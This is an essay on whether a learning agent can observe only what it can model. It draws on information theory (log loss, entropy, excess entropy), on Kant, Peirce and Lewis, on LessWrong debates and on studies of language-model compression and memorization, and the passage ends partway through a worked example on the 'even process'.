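# Can a learning agent observe what it cannot model? The claim that whatever is observable is learnable

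## What it means to observe, to model and to learn

A learning agent is a system that receives inputs, changes its internal state in response, and uses that state to predict or to act. Examples include a rat in a maze, a physicist and a spam filter. Some philosophers and scientists, going back to Immanuel Kant and Charles Sanders Peirce, have argued that such an agent can observe only what it can model, and that everything else reaches it as noise or not at all. This view seems to lead easily to the further thesis that whatever is observable is learnable.

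Both theses use everyday words that have several meanings, and whether they are true depends a good deal on which meanings are chosen. A very simple agent is enough to distinguish these meanings. It is a computer program that reads a string of bits (0s and 1s) one at a time and, before each bit arrives, gives a probability that it will be a 1.

### Three grades of observing

An agent *registers* something if the input changes the agent's state. Suppose the agent is a program that stores only the number of 0s and the number of 1s it has read. Its memory is the same after reading 0011 as after reading 0101, because each contains two 0s and two 1s. The program therefore registers the proportions of the bits but not their order.

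Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, build a mathematical theory on this idea. They start from the world as an external observer would describe it and group together all the world states that leave the agent in the same internal state. Each group counts as a single state of the agent's own world, its *Umwelt*, a term they take from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A "distinction" that the agent can make is any set of world states for which the agent's internal state determines whether the world is in the set. The counting program can make the distinction "more 1s than 0s so far" but not "the last bit was a 1".

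To *detect* a thing, the agent must also be able to tell its presence from its absence. A version of the program might save every bit to a file and never open the file again. If the string contains a hidden message, the message has registered, because the file would be different without it. But nothing else the program does depends on the message. Ay and Löhr point out a similar gap in their own theory. If one sensor responds to one condition and a second sensor to another, it follows that both conditions hold, but the agent may have no part that combines the two.

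To *identify* a thing, the agent must also be able to say what it is. A program that tracks its own errors has detected a change if it raises an alarm because the bits behave differently after the five-thousandth. If it can also report that the bits now alternate, it has identified the new pattern.

### Log loss and entropy

A model is a reusable rule inside the agent that predicts further inputs, either with certainty or with probabilities. A rule that always gives each of two possibilities a probability of 0.5 is a model by this definition. The usual score for comparing models is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to what then happened, measured in bits.

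| Probability given to what then happened | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 0 | infinite |

A predictor that always assigns a probability of 0.5 has a loss of one bit on every prediction. One that assigns 0.9 to an outcome has a small loss when it is right and about twenty-two times that loss when it is wrong, so confident predictions reduce the average loss only if they are right often enough.

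File size is also measured in bits, and arithmetic coding connects it to log loss. This technique turns any predictor into a compressor by giving shorter codes to likelier sequences, and the length of the compressed file equals the predictor's total log loss, up to rounding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) states that "compressing well means modeling well in a log-loss sense". Developers train large language models to minimise log loss, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses it to compare finished models.

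Some loss is unavoidable. If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best possible predictor gives heads a probability of 0.9 at every toss, and its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This minimum is the *entropy* of the source, the average loss when the predictor's probabilities match the true ones. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. Both underconfident and overconfident predictions increase the loss. On the bent coin, a predictor that always gives heads 0.5 loses 1 bit per toss, and one that always gives heads 0.99 loses about 0.68 on average.

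A predictor's loss may be high because the source has high entropy or because the predictor is poor, and the loss alone is not enough to determine which.

### Noise and randomness

Noise is the part of the input that a given agent's best model leaves unpredicted, so it depends on the agent. The string 01010101… is pure noise to the counting program. The program's counts of 0s and 1s stay level, so it keeps giving probabilities near 0.5, and its loss stays at about one bit per bit of input. A program that remembers the last bit soon predicts the same string with almost no loss.

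The same thing happens with real data. Delétang and colleagues used several neural networks as compressors, without counting the size of the networks themselves. A small network they had trained on Wikipedia text compressed a larger body of Wikipedia text to 31% of its size, but it expanded a collection of image patches to 194%, which is much worse than not predicting at all. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, compressed the same patches to 53%. None of the compressors shrank random data.

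The word *random*, unlike *noise*, refers to methods in general. A thing is random if it has no pattern that any method, or any method of a stated kind, could use to predict it better than chance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the strings 1001011100 and 0101010101. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, 1 in 1,024, but the first is in an objective sense more random because it has no discernible pattern. How strict the standard is depends on which methods are allowed. Mathematicians often allow every computer program, however slow. Anything that some program can produce, at any speed, is called *computable*. Cryptographers allow only programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, and a string can be random by their standard and still be computable.

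Finzi and colleagues also define noise formally for an agent with limited computing time. Among the probabilistic models that run within the time limit, they select the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss. That model's expected log loss, which they call time-bounded entropy, is the noise. The length of its program, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that an agent with that much time can extract. A thousand fair coin tosses contain about a thousand bits of noise and next to no structure. An alternating string of any length has little of either, because a tiny program predicts nearly all of it.

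### Three senses of "can be modelled"

Suppose now that the bits arrive in blocks of 51. The first 50 are fair coin tosses, and the last is a copy of the first. Three programs try to predict the last bit of each block.

The counting program can use only models of the form "each bit is a 1 with probability p". These models make up its *hypothesis class*, the set of models a learner can use. The copying rule is not among them, so the program incurs a loss of one bit on every final bit, however long it runs.

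The lookup program keeps a separate record of which bit followed each possible run of 50 bits. One way of filling in those records is equivalent to the copying rule, so the rule is in the program's hypothesis class. But there are more than a quadrillion possible runs, and the program can do better than chance only on runs that have already occurred, so in practice it will not find the rule.

The copying program tests rules of the form "repeat the bit that came k places earlier", for k from 1 to 50. Each wrong value of k fails about half the time, so a dozen blocks usually eliminate them all. After that, the program predicts every final bit without loss.

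So "the final bit can be modelled" may mean that some model of it exists, which is true whichever program is reading. It may mean that the agent's hypothesis class contains a model, which is true of the lookup program and the copying program. Or it may mean that the agent can find the model from data in practice, which is true only of the copying program.

Statistical learning theory has names for the gaps between these senses. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) splits a predictor's excess loss, the amount by which it exceeds the best achievable, into two parts:

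excess loss = (predictor's loss − best loss in the class) + (best loss in the class − best loss possible)

The second bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the hypothesis class lacks the right model. This is why the counting program fails. The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from learning from limited data and is why the lookup program fails. A third error, the optimization error, arises when the search stops at a model worse than the best one for the data in hand. Bottou and Bousquet show in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* that on large problems, the computation needed for the search changes which compromises a learner has to make. Even when the hypothesis class contains a model and there is enough data to pick it out, finding it can take too much computation.

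A thing is *learnable* if a stated kind of agent, given enough input, comes to predict it about as well as it can be predicted. A fair coin is learnable because a program that settles on a probability of 0.5 is predicting it as well as possible. Whether a thing is learnable also depends on the kind of agent. With unlimited time and memory, the lookup program eventually learns the copying rule. But it is not an *efficient learner*, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, because each coin toss added to the block doubles the number of records it has to fill.

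### The modelling claim and the learning claim

The modelling claim is that an agent can observe only what it can model. The learning claim is that an agent can learn whatever it can observe.

The modelling claim is equivalent to the claim that whatever can be observed can be modelled, just as "no one without a ticket gets in" is equivalent to "everyone who gets in has a ticket". It implies that everything observable has a model, but it doesn't imply that an agent can find that model. The learning claim requires this as an additional premise. The lookup program shows that the premise can't be taken for granted, because the final bit has a perfect model in the program's hypothesis class, yet the program doesn't learn it in any realistic time.

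One could try to avoid the extra premise by defining "can be modelled" from the start as "has a model that the agent can find". The step from modelling to learning then becomes almost automatic. But the modelling claim now means that an agent can observe only those things whose models it could find in practice, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument. An argument that supports only the existence of a model, and then concludes that the agent can find one, uses "can be modelled" in two different senses.

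The modelling claim depends as much on what "observe" means as on what "model" means. If "can be modelled" means only that some model exists, the claim is close to empty, because "give each bit probability 0.5" is a model of any string of bits. If "observe" means register and "model" means a model the agent can find, the claim is false. The lookup program's records differ depending on whether the copying rule is in force, so the rule registers, but the program does not find it. If "observe" means identify, the claim is nearly true by definition, since an agent can hardly say what a thing is without some category to put it in. The claim is more interesting if "observe" means detect, because it is then unclear whether an agent can tell a thing's presence from its absence without a usable model of it. The answer depends partly on whether an alarm that signals only that predictions have suddenly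 become worse counts as a model of whatever made them worse.

Whether the learning claim holds also depends on the learner and on what "observe" means. If any learner is allowed, the claim is trivial for anything that has a model, since a program could have the right model built in. If the agent is fixed and "observe" means register, the counting program is a counterexample, because every final bit changes its counts but no amount of input teaches it to predict one. If "observe" means identify, the claim again adds little, because an agent that can say what a thing is already has much of what it would gain by learning. The version worth disputing is that an agent that can detect something could also learn, with a feasible amount of data and computing, to predict it about as well as anything can.

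### An agent smaller than its world

Neither claim can sensibly be about a whole world at once, at least for an agent that lives inside it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a man playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in his head, with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. A fully detailed model of the robot's world would have to include a fully detailed model of the robot, which would be as big as the robot itself.

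Counting memory states gives the same result. A program with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible internal states. A world made up of that memory and one more independent bit has 2,048. At least two states of the world must then leave the program in the same internal state, so the program cannot tell them apart. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) proves a related limit for agents simulated inside a world that can run any computation. The finite size of such an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always patterns of input and output that it cannot produce.

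A small agent can still predict well. Demski and Garrabrant describe a standard guarantee for an agent that spreads its initial trust over many hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict best. If the agent starts by giving a hypothesis a weight of 1 in 1,024, its total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 10 bits, however long the run, even if none of the hypotheses is true. But the guarantee covers only prediction. When no hypothesis is true, the agent's trust may swing between hypotheses forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong.

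Demski and Garrabrant qualify what it means to "hold a model." A small agent might have the correct laws of physics and starting state of its universe, both of which could be quite short to write down, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Such an agent has the right model in one sense, but it still cannot predict most of what happens next.

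## The argument that what cannot be modelled cannot be observed

The claim that an agent can observe only what it can model grew out of an eighteenth-century argument about habit. David Hume held that people expect one event to follow another because they have often experienced the two together and formed a habit of expecting it. Immanuel Kant thought Hume had not explained why the things people experience should regularly occur together, as they must for such a habit to form.

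### Kant's cinnabar

In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant gives the example of cinnabar, a heavy red ore of mercury. If cinnabar were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes light and sometimes heavy, seeing red would never make us think of heavy cinnabar. We also couldn't form associations if people kept turning into different animals, if the longest day of the year sometimes brought fruit and sometimes snow, or if names were applied to different things without any rule. The power to associate would then remain in the mind as "a dead and to us unknown faculty".

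So far the argument is only about learning. Someone surrounded by cinnabar that kept changing unpredictably would form no expectations about it, but might still see it. To rule that out, Kant needs a further argument about what it takes to perceive anything that lasts longer than an instant. Nobody can draw a line in thought without keeping the earlier parts in mind while adding the later ones, and someone counting can reach a total only by remembering that each unit is being added to the ones before. Experience therefore requires the mind to run through its impressions and hold them together, bring back the earlier ones, and recognise under some concept that they belong together. For Kant, a concept works as a rule, so anyone who applies the concept of a body to something expects it to have extension and shape and to resist being pushed through.

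Kant says that impressions that fell under no rule could "crowd in upon the soul" without amounting to experience. They would be "as good as nothing" to us, and he says elsewhere that perceptions without this unity would be "less even than a dream". On this view, such impressions might register, but nobody could use them to detect anything.

Kant uses the word *affinity* for whatever in appearances allows the mind to associate them. If appearances lacked it, he argues, a mind could contain a great deal of consciousness in separate pieces, with no self to which the pieces belonged. He rejects this as impossible, because a person can claim to be conscious of a perception only by ascribing it to a single consciousness, their own. So all appearances must have affinity. Since appearances, on Kant's view, exist only in us, he concludes that the order in nature is something "we ourselves introduce".

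*Matter in Mind*, which defends Kant, acknowledges that readers often think him confused in this part of the book. It notes that he first treats the mind's power of reproduction as a priori (independent of experience) and later says that it rests on empirical conditions. Kenneth Westphal, in *Kant, Hegel, and the Transcendental Material Conditions of Possible Experience*, uses affinity to argue against Kant's idealism. He takes the word to mean the degree of regularity that the content of our sensations must have for us to have any experience. The mind may supply the forms of time and space and the concept of cause, but whether redness and heaviness occur together in cinnabar seems to be a fact about what the mind receives.

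Even if Kant is right about where order comes from, his argument also leaves a gap that matters more for observing and learning, because a series of perceptions can belong to one consciousness without being predictable. Someone can watch a hundred tosses of a fair coin, recognise each as heads or tails, remember the order and truthfully say that they saw them all. The coin has to keep its shape and heads has to stay recognisable from one toss to the next, but this regularity doesn't make the next toss predictable. Kant believed that every event follows from something earlier according to a rule. But he also said that we learn many particular laws through experience, and his argument doesn't guarantee that an observer will find the law behind a given event.

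### Peirce's world of chance

Charles Sanders Peirce extended Kant's answer to all reasoning from experience. Suppose someone takes a handful of beans from a bag and all of them are purple. As Peirce applies Kant's principle, whatever holds throughout an experience must come from the conditions of that experience. The condition here is that every bean came from this bag, so the bag's contents must explain the colour. Peirce saw induction as sampling, and he argued that it must succeed in the long run because reality is simply what sufficient investigation would lead people to believe. This comes close to making the learning claim true by definition, though Peirce doesn't specify how long the investigation would take or who would carry it out.

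In "The Order of Nature" (1878), Peirce asked whether the world is any more orderly than one governed purely by chance. He points out that "every A is B" means that one combination of characters, A without B, never occurs. A world without laws would therefore leave out no combination. Two different things cannot agree in every character, since they differ at least in where they are, so each combination would occur exactly once. If the only basic characters were *hard*, *sweet*, *fragrant*, *green* and *bright*, there would be 2⁵ = 32 objects, one for each combination, ranging from an object with all five characters to an object with none. Peirce remarks that nothing more systematic could be imagined.

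He then proves that the idea contradicts itself. The proof starts from the theorem that the members of any group of things share some character that nothing else has. Given two things, A and B, everything else has both the character of not being A and the character of not being B. Peirce calls this combination "A-B-lessness". Only A and B lack it, so lacking it is a character that they alone share. The same construction works for a group of any size.

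The number of characters in a world therefore depends only on how many things there are. Five things form 32 groups, counting the empty one, so there are 32 characters. Thirty-two things form 2³² groups, or 4,294,967,296. But the chance world allowed only 3⁵ = 243 characters, one for each way of requiring, excluding or ignoring each of the basic five. If every character counts equally, no world is more orderly than another, because logic alone fixes all the relations between characters.

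Peirce's solution is to count only the characters that matter to some living being. He imagines a world whose regularities never touch anything that we perceive or care about. No action in it would have important consequences, and nothing would stimulate thought. We would have no memory either, because memory depends on a law of our own bodies. We would relate to that world as inanimate objects relate to ours. He concludes that a chance world is just the actual world as it would appear to an animal with almost no intelligence, such as a polyp, which would find hardly any order in it.

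The polyp is another case of noise that depends on the agent. If every collection of things has a pattern, saying that a collection has one rules nothing out. Peirce shows how easy patterns are to find. The first five poets in a biographical dictionary died at the ages of 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45, and for each age the difference between the two digits, divided by three, leaves a remainder of one. He lists two more such agreements and says that there is no end to them. A pattern that someone chose before looking at the sample can support a prediction straight away, but one they found by searching the sample is only a suggestion and needs a second sample to test it.

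Peirce is less helpful on whether the polyp fails to observe the order around it or only fails to predict it. His extreme case is an observer without memory, which would learn nothing in any world, however regular. The harder case is a creature with a good memory that faces one thing it cannot predict.

### Lewis on recognising a thing

C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher with access to Peirce's unpublished papers, went further in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), arguing that a world without any order is inconceivable. Kant had worried about whether experience must fit the mind's concepts, and Hume about whether the future must resemble the past. As Henri Wagner reads him, Lewis thought both problems misguided because they presuppose that we can conceive of a total lack of order.

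Lewis's reason is that recognising a thing involves having expectations about it. *Mind and the World-Order by C.I. Lewis* (Benjamin and Roth, 2022) retells his example of a penny that looks round. Nobody can be mistaken about that bare look, which is part of what Lewis calls the *given*, and for that reason he does not call awareness of it knowledge. To judge that the penny *is* round is to expect, for instance, that it will appear elliptical from another angle. If enough of these expectations fail, the observer withdraws the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* makes the same point about seeing a table and hallucinating one, which differ in what a person should expect to feel on reaching out a hand. This is why Lewis held that only a being that acts can know anything.

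In a world where anything could turn up with anything else, there would be no apples, because an apple is a look, a taste and a feel that tend to go together. Lewis's Principle A accordingly denies that every identifiable thing in experience could be equally associated with every other. Cheng (1969), in *An “A Priori Analytical” Justification of Induction*, observes that even "This is an apple" contains a generalisation about what will happen if one acts on the thing in certain ways. Lewis likened his principle to John Maynard Keynes's idea that the universe contains only a limited amount of independent variety. Cheng corrects this comparison, since Keynes's idea is a hypothesis that rests on evidence about nature, whereas Cheng takes Lewis's principle to be analytic, true in virtue of meaning.

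Principle A seems to me the best support for the modelling claim, as long as "observe" means "identify". But a principle that is true because of what its words mean cannot show how much order there is. Principle A would hold even in a world where two things went together only slightly more often than the rest.

Lewis's more ambitious Principle B holds that wherever events look random, we can find order by analysing them into simpler elements, by taking in a larger whole or by ignoring some of the detail. For example, a single toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but a thousand tosses will nearly always include between 450 and 550 heads. This order in the total does not help an observer predict the next toss.

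Principle C concerns statistics. Lewis argues that because the future becomes the past, someone who keeps revising a statistical forecast in light of what happens must predict more successfully than someone who does not. This claim is too strong. If a coin is fair, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses one bit per toss. A forecaster who also starts at 0.5 but revises by a standard rule will give heads a probability of two-thirds after seeing one head, and so has an expected loss of about 1.09 bits on the next toss. With more tosses, the second forecaster's expected loss falls towards one bit, but never below it.

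Lewis accepted that some things lie beyond human perception, since dogs can smell things we cannot. But he denied that anything lies beyond human conception, arguing that nobody could even state the alternative. Donald Davidson later applied this line of thought to languages.

### Prediction and survival

More recent versions of the argument start from survival. *Physics has laws, the Universe might not* (2018), a post on the online forum LessWrong by a contributor called shminux, sets one out. An observer that knows a physical law can predict later observations from current ones. Conversely, an observer that can predict must contain some model, even one as crude as a caveman's rule that a rock falls when he lets go of it. The model becomes a law when the observer can reuse it in similar circumstances. On these definitions, predictability and laws amount to the same thing. The laws are parts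 of observers, and the universe may have none of its own.

One commenter objected that any universe we can talk about has laws in some sense, because even a universe of random strings has a short and orderly description, "the uniform distribution over strings of length n". Another replied that a short computation can produce a random universe in which nobody inside would find anything like a law of nature. So a universe can have laws that are visible from outside but that nobody inside can observe.

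In an exchange the following year, a commenter asked shminux why our observations should have any structure, when the great majority of possible sequences have none. The commenter was right about the sequences, since fewer than 1 in 1,024 bit strings of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. There are too few short descriptions for more. shminux answered that if we can observe anything, our observations must be somewhat predictable, and challenged the commenter to describe a wholly unpredictable world that contained agents. Agents in such a world could not find food or even breathe, since a breathing body, in shminux's sense, anticipates that breathing will keep it alive. The commenter offered a learning program that reads only random bits, which shminux thought contrived but interesting. The commenter also complained that the answer moved the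 question back a step, to why we can observe anything. That seems right, because the fact that we would not be here without order may make the order unsurprising but does not explain where it comes from.

William Benzon drew a broader conclusion in a note on why language models can learn from text. He writes that there is no a priori reason why the world has to be learnable, but that if it were not, we would not exist, and probably neither would most animals. He concludes that the world is learnable, and that human senses and movements fit whatever structure makes it so. Text reflects that structure indirectly, which lets a statistical model learn it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made a related conjecture about patterns in nature.

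Stephen Wolfram's *Observer Theory* gives the most detailed account of what such an agent does with its inputs. Like Ay and Löhr, Wolfram starts from the many states of the world that an observer treats as one. For example, molecules of gas in a cylinder strike a piston one by one, each transferring a tiny amount of momentum. The forces holding the piston together are much stronger than these blows, so it moves as a single solid object and responds only to their total. Countless arrangements of the molecules produce the same pressure. In Wolfram's view, the eye and nearly all scientific instruments work the same way. The amount of grouping has to be right, because an observer that gave the same output for every input would observe nothing.

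Wolfram combines this with the thesis that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method of predicting them takes much less work than running through all the steps. An observer with limited computing power cannot follow such a process in detail and so describes the detail as random. But Wolfram holds that irreducible processes always contain "slices" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists, and that observers depend on these. People also avoid places subject to unpredictable natural forces, or build shelters against them, and so stay where they can predict well enough to go on being observers.

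### The argument in steps

Put together, these versions yield the following argument.

1. An agent persists only if it can predict some of its inputs.
2. Its memory and computing power are limited, so it picks out only what helps it predict.
3. Everything else is noise to it, or does not reach it at all.
4. Therefore an agent can observe only what it can model.
5. An agent can learn whatever it can model.
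6. Therefore an agent can learn whatever it can observe.

None of these writers puts forward all six steps. Step 4 is the modelling claim and step 6 is the learning claim.

The premise that agents must predict in order to persist is plausible for animals, though much of the prediction is inherited. A newborn baby does not learn from experience to breathe, so if breathing embodies a model, that model evolved. The premise is false for learning agents in general. Someone else can keep a program running regardless of what it reads, and the program's existence then depends on predictions that its owner and electricity supplier make.

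The second premise starts from the fact that an agent smaller than its world cannot keep every distinction, but it does not follow that the agent keeps only the useful ones. Natural selection removes features that reduce fitness too much, but a useless sensitivity that barely affects fitness can last indefinitely. A worse problem is that an agent does not know in advance what will help. If it discarded every input that its present model could not use, it would have no material from which to build a better model and would never learn anything new. On this reading, the premise supports the modelling claim but undermines the learning claim. A defender can say instead that the agent picks out whatever helps it predict or might help it later, but that could be almost any input.

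The third premise fails to distinguish observing noise from observing nothing. The static on an old television is very unpredictable, yet anyone in the room can tell whether it is on the screen. Wolfram's remark about shelter supports the same point, because people who avoid a place for its unpredictable storms must have noticed the storms. One could reply that these people do have models. The viewer's model is that each dot is as likely to be light as dark, and the model of those avoiding the storms is that one may come at any time. But counting such minimal models preserves the modelling claim only by making it nearly empty, as counting the rule "give each bit probability 0.5" did.

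Step 5, the extra premise that the learning claim needs, has the least support. Kant and Lewis argue that there must be some order, but they do not show that a given agent can find a given piece of it. Peirce guarantees success, but only for an inquiry without limits. Wolfram nearly denies the step. The rule behind an intricate pattern may be very short, but working out the pattern from the rule can take an irreducible amount of computation, and working back from the pattern to the rule can take even more. He thinks the slices of reducibility guarantee that science can always, in principle, make further progress, but this still leaves room for observations that nobody ever learns to predict.

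### Some things and everything

The argument from survival starts from the fact that agents exist, which implies at most that some of what they meet is predictable. It would be a mistake to conclude that all of it is. Similarly, a restaurant that stays open for years must make money on some of its dishes, but not necessarily on every one.

A fishing village can live for centuries by predicting tides and seasons. The villagers also feel every gust of wind, but they cannot predict when the next one will come. Their survival is evidence that tides are learnable, but not that gusts are. Benzon's short argument therefore fails if "the existing world is learnable" means all of it. His evidence supports the smaller conclusion that the world contains enough learnable structure for animals to live on.

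Kant and Lewis tried to make the argument cover everything an agent observes. Kant relies on the unity of consciousness, but a person can watch a hundred coin tosses in one consciousness without being able to predict the next. Lewis relies on Principle B, which lets us find order in a random sequence by considering something other than its individual members. I know of no version of the argument that gets from a claim about agents to a claim about everything they observe without a step of this kind.

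### Laws that change every Sunday

The commenter who questioned shminux in 2019 also saw a problem with the amount of predictability. Even if observing implies some predictability, it does not imply as much as we find, and it does not rule out laws of physics that change every Sunday. shminux replied that the two of them should first settle whether observing implies any predictability, and only then ask how much there is, what it depends on and what a weekly change of laws "would actually mean observationally".

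Suppose the properties of things changed every Sunday. If the changes affected chemistry, observers' bodies would stop working on the first Sunday. But the changes might spare bodies and affect things like Kant's cinnabar, which could be red and heavy one week and black and light the next. People who needed a day to learn its new properties would predict them well for the other six. They would notice each change when their predictions suddenly began to fail, and after a few months they would expect a change every Sunday. If the properties followed a four-week cycle, they could learn that too. If each week's properties had no connection with those of any earlier week, people would know every Saturday that cinnabar was about to change, but not how. They could survive like this for generations, observing new properties every week that they never learned to predict.

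A single change would be a worse problem, because laws that held throughout history and then changed next Sunday would be consistent with every fact about who has survived so far. This is Hume's problem again, and an argument from past survival cannot solve it.

In a comment beneath Benzon's note, shminux conceded that a world must be somewhat predictable from the inside for long-lived patterns such as people and bacteria to exist in it. But shminux argued that predictability at a coarse scale does not guarantee predictability at finer scales, and that beyond some point things may look random to us. shminux hoped there was no such limit but thought we might already have reached it, and that some open questions in cosmology and particle physics, or the nature of consciousness, might be unknowable. shminux's only reason for optimism was that inquiry had worked so far, though unevenly.

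The commenter in the 2019 exchange was more hopeful, and expected physics to one day reach a model after which no experiment would surprise anyone. shminux replied that this had not happened in millennia of trying, and that calling reality "efficiently knowable" was a bold prediction without evidence. The commenter answered that theories had steadily improved over that time, and took this as evidence that a complete one existed. But steady improvement fits both views, since one cannot tell from a falling loss how far it can fall.

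## Random bits, and rules that look random to a simple learner

The learning program that the commenter described to shminux in 2019 might be a neural network that reads its bits from a quantum random-number generator. The commenter called quantum bits random in the purest sense. An ordinary generator would not work here, because it computes its bits from a short starting value and so follows a rule. With quantum bits, no setting of the network's weights predicts the next bit better than any other.

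shminux replied that the program runs on lawful hardware, so its existence already proves that something is predictable, and added that writing a program takes some predictability too. The commenter had anticipated the first point and answered that the hardware's regularity doesn't help the learner. A simple feed-forward network, which passes each input straight through to an output, can never discover its own existence, and a learner that did discover it would be no better at guessing the next bit.

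I think both were right, but about different things. An observer's hardware is ordered, so any world with an observer in it contains some order. But the modelling claim is about the stream of input the observer receives, and here that stream has no order.

### Whether "fair coin" is a model

The learner can still settle on a probability of 0.5 for every bit. By the definitions used so far, that is a model, and the stream is learnable.

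A model can also need some training before it predicts random data as well as chance. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, gave language models sequences of 64 random tokens (the units of text that these models read), drawing each token from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, which is exactly the loss of a program that treats all the tokens as equally likely. Before any training on such sequences, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B had an average loss of 1,068 bits and Pythia-70M had one of 1,958. Both did much worse than chance because their predictions followed the statistics of ordinary text.

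Further training made the models better at predicting these particular sequences but taught them almost nothing they could use on others. When Tan and colleagues repeatedly trained a small set of about 550,000 added weights on 800 sequences, Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the information in those sequences. In similar runs on a much smaller model, they also tested 1,024 sequences that the model had never seen, and the average saving was less than a quarter of a bit out of 704. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that models they trained from scratch on random data could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. A stored sequence isn't a model in the sense used here, because it predicts nothing unless the same sequence appears again. In a random stream that never repeats, a learner can learn only that each bit has a 0.5 probability of being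 1.

Whether the random-bit learner refutes the modelling claim depends on what counts as a model. If the rule "give each bit probability 0.5" counts, the learner does not refute the claim, but the claim is then close to empty, as with television static. If a model has to beat chance, the learner does refute it, because it can tell each 0 from each 1 but has no model of which will come next. A reasonable middle position is that models that give only probabilities differ in how much structure they contain. The fair-coin model contains almost no structure. However, Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who cannot predict the state of a chaotic system far ahead may still learn a meaningful distribution over its states. Such a distribution can take a long program to describe, so a model of this kind may contain a lot of structure.

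Calling a stream a fair coin still means claiming that it has no usable pattern, which could be false. A learner can miss a pattern that exists or see one where there is none.

### Patterns in pure noise

Suppose 1,024 people each write down a random guess at the next ten tosses of a fair coin, without consulting one another. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, so each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that everyone fails is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person gets every toss right is about 63%. Anyone who does still has a one-half chance of guessing the eleventh toss correctly.

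Under log loss, a guess that is right ten times saves 10 bits compared with a constant prediction of 0.5. There is no net gain, because it also takes 10 bits to specify which of the 1,024 possible guesses to use.

The same thing can happen to one person who keeps looking, as with Peirce's five poets, who died at 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. Besides the agreement in the differences between the digits, he noticed that the first digit raised to the power of the second always leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, and that the prime factors of each age, plus 1, sum to a multiple of three. (For 48, that is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 12.) Two of the ages are the same, so a pattern of this kind has to fit only four different numbers. If the three remainders are equally likely, the probability that it fits all four is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. Anyone who tries 81 unrelated patterns of this kind again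 has about a 63% chance of finding one that fits. None of Peirce's three patterns fits John Keats, who died at 25.

Peirce's remedy of naming the pattern before taking the sample still lets a person test a limited number of patterns on the same sample, though with less confidence that all the conclusions will be right. If someone names ten different guesses before the ten tosses, the chance that one of them will be completely right is only about 1%. Peirce also thought that people are interested in only a moderate number of characteristics in any class of things, which has much the same effect as naming them beforehand.

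A learner's hypothesis class can limit false patterns because it fixes in advance which patterns the learner will consider. A learner with a small class rarely finds false patterns in a long stream, but the class may leave out the true one.

### Alternating bits

The counting program loses one bit per symbol on alternating bits, while a program that remembers one symbol loses almost nothing. The counting program models both alternating bits and quantum bits as a fair coin, which is correct only for the quantum bits, and its counts and loss don't distinguish the two streams.

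Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, worked out how much a learner overestimates randomness in this way. A learner that slides a ten-symbol window along the alternating stream and records how often each block appears finds only two blocks, 0101010101 and 1010101010, in equal numbers. There is therefore one bit of uncertainty about which block it will see. If the learner divides that bit by ten symbols, it estimates the randomness at 0.1 bits per symbol, when the true figure is zero. With a window of one symbol, the learner is a counter and its estimate rises to one bit per symbol.

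The single bit of uncertainty is about where in its cycle the stream is. Crutchfield and Feldman call the general version of this quantity the *excess entropy*, E, and show that it equals the information that the stream's past carries about its future. For a wide enough window of L symbols, the uncertainty of a block is

H(L) = E + hL

where h is the true randomness per symbol. Dividing by L gives h + E/L. In *Synchronizing to the Environment* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001), which applies the theory to learning agents, they describe the extra E/L as memory that the agent has ignored and so converted into apparent randomness.

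The same thing happens with any repeating stream. One that repeats 10000 has no randomness, but to a counter it looks like a biased coin that lands 1 a fifth of the time, with an entropy of 0.72 bits per symbol. Its excess entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, because an observer might start at any of five places in the cycle. Even an observer who already knows the pattern needs 2.8 symbols on average to find the right place in it. If the repeated block is 10101, the average is 3.2.

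A wider window reduces the error, but the number of possible blocks doubles with every extra symbol. At 20 symbols there are more than a million possible blocks, too many for a learner with a short stream to estimate how common each one is.

### Runs of even length

The alternating stream has no real randomness. The next example, which Crutchfield and Feldman call the even process, mixes randomness with a rule. It comes from tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing 0 for tails and 11 for heads. A typical stretch is 0110011110, in which every complete run of 1s has an even length.

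Half the tosses produce one symbol and half produce two, so the average is 1.5 symbols per toss. Each toss supplies one bit of randomness, and the true randomness is therefore 1/1.5 = 2/3, or 0.667 bits per symbol. Two tosses produce on average two 1s and one 0, so two-thirds of the symbols are 1s. The counting program ends up giving a 1 a probability of 2/3, and its average loss is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

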